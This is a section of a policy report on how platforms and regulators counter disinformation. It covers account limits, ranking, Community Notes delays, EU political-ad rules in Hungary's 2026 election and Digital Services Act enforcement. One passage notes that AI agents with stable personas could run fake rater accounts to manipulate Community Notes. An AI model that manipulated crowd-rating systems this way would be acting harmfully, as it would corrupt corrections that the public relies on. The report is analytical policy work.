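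## What platforms and regulators can do: accounts, ranking, advertising and labels

Thirteen days before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 12, 2026, someone opened a Facebook profile under the name Spingler Károly, with a photo of a Russian businessman. Within days its owner had spent about €5,000 on at least 34 ads that promoted the government's views or attacked the main opposition party, Tisza. Meta removed many of them, but at least 6.8 million users had already seen them, according to Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Hungary has fewer than ten million people, so that figure probably adds up the audiences of separate ads, counting many people more than once.

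Meta had several chances to stop those ads after they were created, because it hosted the profile, took the money, reviewed the ads and chose who saw them. No safeguard in a language model could have stopped them at that stage.

### New accounts, fake accounts and identity checks

If Meta had made new profiles wait two weeks before advertising, the Spingler ads could not have run until the day after the vote. Meta already makes people wait before they can write corrections under other people's posts, which is less risky than advertising. They need an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

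Limits on new accounts, including caps on how often they can post, make closed accounts harder to replace. They also slow down honest newcomers, such as a residents' group that forms a week before a vote on its water supply. Operators can get around the limits by buying or reviving old accounts, as some already do on X. The limits' effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the accounts that operators decided not to open.

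Platforms can also remove whole networks of fake accounts. Investigators look for signs of a single operator, such as shared devices, shared payment cards, or accounts that post the same link within minutes of each other. Using a language model to reword every post doesn't hide these signs.

The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success. In the Fish Food operation, closing the largest account would have prevented more than 150,000 views on one tweet, while closing the smallest would have prevented 57. Fast removal may have helped keep the campaign against Sanae Takaichi small, but nobody knows how many views the closed accounts would otherwise have received.

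Real volunteers who post the same slogan at the same hour can look like a fake network. The usual answer is for platforms to act on deception about who is posting, whatever the opinion. Outsiders need evidence to check that platforms do this. *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, describes a report TikTok received during the Hungarian campaign about 105 accounts that seemed to be working together. TikTok quickly closed the case, found no violation and gave no explanation. It may have been right, but the researchers could not tell whether anyone had properly reviewed the accounts.

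A personhood check would go further and ask account holders to prove that they are real, distinct people, ideally without revealing their names. This would seriously hinder a swarm of 1,500 AI accounts, but it would not have stopped Dark Clark, whose researchers were real, or an operator who pays people to lend their credentials. It could also exclude people without documents and deter dissidents who don't trust the promise of anonymity. The EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify users, as the Polish regulator UKE notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), but it does prohibit them from falsely claiming that they have.

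### Sharing and ranking

Friction is anything that makes sharing slightly harder, such as a prompt to read an article first or a cap on how many chats a user can forward a message to. Small changes can have large effects because every share creates further chances to share. Suppose 100 people see the false claim about the town's tap water, and every 100 people who see it pass it on to 120 more. After ten rounds about 3,200 people have seen it, and the number is still growing. If friction prevents a quarter of the shares, every 100 people reach only 90 others, and the claim stops spreading after reaching about 1,000.

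On X, though, sharing seems to account for only part of a post's views. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that when a correction appeared under misleading posts, later reposts fell by 46.1 percent but later views fell by only 13.5 percent. Many viewers presumably saw the posts because they followed the author or because X's ranking algorithm selected the posts for them. Adding friction to sharing should therefore limit spread more on WhatsApp, where messages travel only by forwarding, while changes to ranking should limit it more on X or Instagram.

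A platform could, for example, stop recommending health videos by people who claim to be doctors until it has checked their credentials. Followers could still watch the videos. The fake doctors on Instagram, who depend on recommendations, would probably lose most of their audience.

The main objection to demoting posts is that authors may never find out, and so can't appeal. Platforms could fix that by notifying them. Users can see when sharing is made harder, but this friction slows accurate warnings as much as false ones.

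### How quickly corrections appear

In X's Community Notes program, enrolled users write and rate corrections. X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, so a thousand helpful ratings from one political camp are not enough.

Notes work well once they are visible. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) used the repost histories of 237,677 posts and found that a displayed note reduced later reposts by 62 percent, compared with similar posts without one, and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted their posts. Slaughter's estimate of 46.1 percent is lower, but it covers only the spring of 2023, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective over time.

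But notes arrive late. The median delay between a post and its note was 18.1 hours, while posts typically got half their reposts in the first 6.25 hours. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes prevented only 11.6 percent of reposts and 5.5 percent of views. The table shows how much a note's effect depends on how soon it appears.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts (%) | Cut in total reposts (%) |
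|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6 | 24.9 |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1 | 12.3 |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8 | 4.3 |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2 | 0.1 |

Posts that received the slowest notes got 13.6 percent more views after the note than expected, so these notes may have drawn attention to posts people had forgotten.

A note can also reduce a post's effect on each person who reads the note, which repost counts don't measure. But the noted posts averaged 2.73 million views, and the published estimates imply that about 1.7 million of those, roughly five in eight, came before the note appeared.

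These figures also describe only the posts that got a note. In Slaughter's sample, 16.9 percent did, although some of the others may not have deserved one. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that health posts get their first note after a median of 10.4 hours and a verdict after another 7.2 hours, and that 87.9 percent of health notes never collect enough ratings for a verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that this happened more often on health and politics.

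Language models can help write notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an AI writer submitted notes on X and had 13 percent of them displayed, a higher rate than about 85 percent of individual human writers achieved. But its displayed notes took a median of 7.4 hours to appear, compared with 5.9 hours for those by humans. The comparison isn't quite fair, because X's system put the AI writer at a disadvantage in collecting ratings. Still, a model can write a note in seconds, but the note then has to wait for ratings. Starting earlier would get notes displayed sooner. It would also improve their chances of being displayed at all, since *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later were less likely to succeed.

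Tailoring makes the shortage of raters worse. Each note is attached to one post, so a false story in 150 versions may need 150 notes. X can copy a note to other posts with the same image or video, and Meta can copy one to nearly identical posts if contributors agree, but neither method covers reworded text.

Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tried matching notes to posts by claim instead of wording. They took 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026 and found 140 of them on Bluesky, a smaller network, in 916 posts. For almost half of those posts, X already had a helpful note when the Bluesky post appeared, so the correction could have been shown from the start. Their automatic system found about 70 percent of the known matches, but about 27 percent of the notes it applied did not fit the post, too many to publish without human review.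 That review should still be much quicker than writing and rating a new note.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking program, in which outside organizations rated posts, with notes like those on X. Under the old program, Meta also reduced the spread of posts rated false, but a note on Facebook or Instagram doesn't affect how widely people can see or share the post. Ads and posts with a limited audience can't receive notes, so a tap-water rumor in a private residents' group couldn't get one.

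Meta reports that Community Notes now labels twice as many American posts per day as its old fact-checking program did. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found that only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's US bureau since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Both figures could be right, since contributors may be adding many notes to posts that no fact-checker would have chosen. The daily total is therefore a poor guide to whether the program deals with dangerous claims.

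Meta has kept its fact-checkers elsewhere for now and began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. Its Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, expressed "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because they appear late and in small numbers. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* also warns that operators could enroll fake accounts as raters. The operators would need accounts on both sides of a political divide, each with a history of plausible ratings. AI agents with stable personas would be well suited to running such accounts.

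Meta still removes some false claims itself, including health misinformation "likely to directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm". A video telling people to drink bleach would clearly qualify. "Dr. Claire" is a much less clear case, because high blood pressure does its damage over years. So is a false claim that sunscreen causes cancer, which might take decades to harm anyone. Most of the health disinformation in this report is similarly slow to cause harm, so in the United States Meta relies mainly on notes to counter it. The corresponding political rule covers content likely to interfere directly with political processes, which should include a false polling date but not an invented scandal.

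### Political advertising in the EU

Since October 10, 2025, political ads in the EU have had to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser used targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy them in the three months before an election or referendum. The European Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025) explains that online targeting may use personal data only if the person has given separate, explicit consent for political advertising. The rules forbid profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin, even with consent, but they don't regulate what the ads can claim.

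Google and Meta chose to stop selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with its new rules on them. Google announced its decision eleven months before the rules applied, in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024). Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025).

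Hungary's campaign was an early test of these bans, and they worked poorly. The University of Agder's *Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory* reports that the think tank Political Capital found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms in January and February 2026, and that 456 came from actors linked to the governing party, Fidesz. One pro-government group had spent at least €200,000 on 183 ads since the ban began. Meta eventually classified 84 percent of them as political, often after they had reached many people.

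Voltsichina and colleagues followed a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"), which posed as a supporter of a small opposition party. That party denied any connection, as did another party promoted by similar ads. The ads were presumably meant to draw voters away from Tisza, so they are an example of disinformation tailored to opposition supporters. In 50 days, the page ran 121 ads using just five AI-generated videos. Meta typically acted on reported ads within a day, but in 96 percent of cases the operators were running the same video again by the day after the previous ad ended.

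Meta treated each ad as a separate offense. Blocking the page, or automatically recognizing the same five videos, would have made the operators work harder. They could have made new videos cheaply with AI, but they never needed to. Google did worse. It removed none of 15 ads that Political Capital reported, although they were nearly identical to ads that Meta had taken down.

The bans also made political advertising harder to study. When Google removes an ad for breaking its rules, researchers can no longer see its content. An EU archive of political ads was due no earlier than April 2026, according to AlgoSoc. Hungary had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the campaign. Liberties concludes that influence moved into less visible forms, such as undeclared ads and paid influencers. Most of the evidence comes from groups that were looking for violations, and these groups can't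 tell how many ads the bans prevented.

Tisza won by a wide margin. Fidesz had governed for 16 years and would have had many loyal voters anyway, so its 36 percent of the vote doesn't show that its campaign had a significant impact, although Political Capital (2026) interprets it that way.

### Can wording get around limits on targeting?

In the live advertising trial, wording alone raised the share of women in an ad's audience by about eight percentage points. A law that only limited which groups an advertiser can select would not cover this effect.

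The EU regulation is broader because its conditions cover "targeting or ad-delivery techniques" that involve personal data, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. When Meta uses a woman's past behavior to predict which ad wording she will react to, it is using her data to deliver the ad, so for a political ad it would need her consent.

This protection has gaps. The click history of someone who consents may reveal her politics or religion fairly well, even if no database field names them. An ad that the platform fails to recognize as political goes through the ordinary system with all its predictions, which happened hundreds of times in Hungary. The rules also don't cover ads for fake remedies, which aren't political, or the ranking of unpaid posts.

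Limits on audience selection are still worth having. An advertiser who can ask for women usually gets an audience made up mostly of women, while in the trial even the wording that drew the highest share of women left them in the minority. To control targeting through wording, regulators could require platforms to report who saw each ad, not just whom the advertiser requested. Regulators could then compare the audiences of differently worded versions, as the researchers did.

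### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public health, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* notes that these risks include coordinated fake accounts and recommendation systems that spread disinformation. The Act doesn't list false claims that platforms must delete.

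The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued its first fine on December 5, 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes three transparency failures: X sold blue check marks that misled users about who was behind an account, ran an archive of ads that researchers couldn't properly use, and obstructed their access to public data. The check marks matter for disinformation because the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread through accounts that had them. But the Commission did not fine X for spreading falsehoods, and a separate inquiry into the platform's measures against information manipulation was still open that month, The Independent (Uganda) reported.

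Other cases up to March 2026 also concerned transparency. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, which could lead to fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, as PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* reports. It later accepted TikTok's commitments to improve its ad archive, with deadlines of 2 to 12 months, according to GRC Report's *Europe Begins Digital Services Act Enforcement with X Fine*.

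In most of these cases, only the platforms know who saw what, and better access to data would help with that. But the DSA is far too slow to stop a campaign. The case against X took almost two years, whereas Kutyakalandok needed 50 days. The DSA can only work by making platforms prepare beforehand, and they will do so only if they expect penalties for failing. For that reason, Voltsichina and colleagues want the Commission to investigate all three platforms over Hungary.

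The Commission itself has not been very open. It did not publish its decision against X, which became public in January 2026 only because a US House committee released it, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026).

### Fewer warnings from Washington

In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania. Federal agencies quickly identified it as Russian disinformation, according to Newsday. The Trump administration has since cut much of the government's capacity to issue such warnings. The FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared its findings with state officials and social media companies. According to the Brennan Center, the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center lost many of its duties to other offices. Jessica Brandt, whose analysis of chatbots and the Talarico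 video appears above, ran that center during the 2024 election.

State officials also lost help. Three of them told NOTUS that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had stopped providing election-specific support (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*). CISA held one of its first broad calls with state officials 85 days before the 2026 midterms (PBS News, *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*). Two days before the vote, CNN described the channels for passing on warnings of foreign threats as "at their weakest since the 2016 vote" (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

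Senior Democrats in Congress urged platforms and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*.

Nobody has shown that these cuts changed what voters believed. In Talarico's case, private organizations debunked the video and attributed it to a Russian operation about a day after it appeared, a reasonable speed even by 2024 standards. They probably did so because he was a famous candidate in a close national contest. They are less likely to investigate when a county clerk hears that a false polling date is circulating on WhatsApp. Private analysts also lack the intercepted messages and other secret evidence that can link an operation to a government.

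### Who decides what is false?

Meta justifies its move to notes partly by arguing that it shouldn't be the "arbiters of truth". The worry is reasonable, because whoever applies a rule against false claims will sometimes remove a true one, particularly about a new disease. A government that can order removals can also use that power against its critics.

Notes avoid part of this problem because they add information and leave the post up, and the Oversight Board agrees that they could improve freedom of expression. But they depend on raters who can speak freely. In a repressive country, government supporters could take over the ratings, and the police might try to identify contributors. The Board recommends that Meta initially leave out such countries and countries with a history of large disinformation networks, although people there may need corrections the most.

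Rules about conduct raise fewer difficulties. A platform does not have to judge Tisza's policies to act against a hidden sponsor, a stolen photo or a repost of an ad it has already removed. Such rules would have covered most of the Hungarian ads. They can still be too broad, as the bans by Meta and Google were, because those bans took away a cheap way for honest candidates to reach voters but did not stop candidates who were willing to break the rules from using it.

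Contacts between governments and platforms are harder to judge. When an official reports a lawful post, the company may delete it to avoid trouble, and its author will never know why. Publishing the official's warning would reduce that danger, because everyone could see the evidence and the platform could decide for itself. Agencies could also publish a record of the posts they report, delayed where an investigation requires it. These measures would protect speech better than having no warnings at all.

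### Labels on AI content, and measures that don't depend on AI

*Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that watermarks, provenance records and AI detection "solve a non-problem", and that platforms should strengthen older defenses such as fact-checking. For example, Storm-1516 used a paid actor to falsely accuse one former teacher, Tim Walz, in 2024 and an AI-generated former pupil to falsely accuse another, Talarico, in 2026. A label for AI content would have applied only to the second video, although the lie was essentially the same. Removing the account, limiting its reach because it was new, or attaching a correction would have worked equally well against both.

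A platform that wants to stop 150 written versions of a false story has to recognize the story or the accounts behind it, regardless of who or what wrote each version. AI detection would raise false alarms and would also miss any version that a person wrote.

Labels may also lead people to assume that anything without one is genuine, which would help fakes that go unlabeled. Platforms also apply labels unevenly. Meta removed two of three Hungarian Facebook pages that had posted unlabeled AI videos of politicians and apparently did nothing about the third, although its policy was to label such videos.

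But the argument goes too far for images and video. In Slaughter's data, notes that raised concerns about altered media had some of the largest effects on reposts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people care whether a recording is real. A label is most useful when a claim depends on someone who doesn't exist. Viewers who see "AI-generated" under Dr. Huang's cure for kidney stones learn that no doctor is recommending it. The same label under a two-sentence comment about Ukraine would give readers little reason to doubt the claim.
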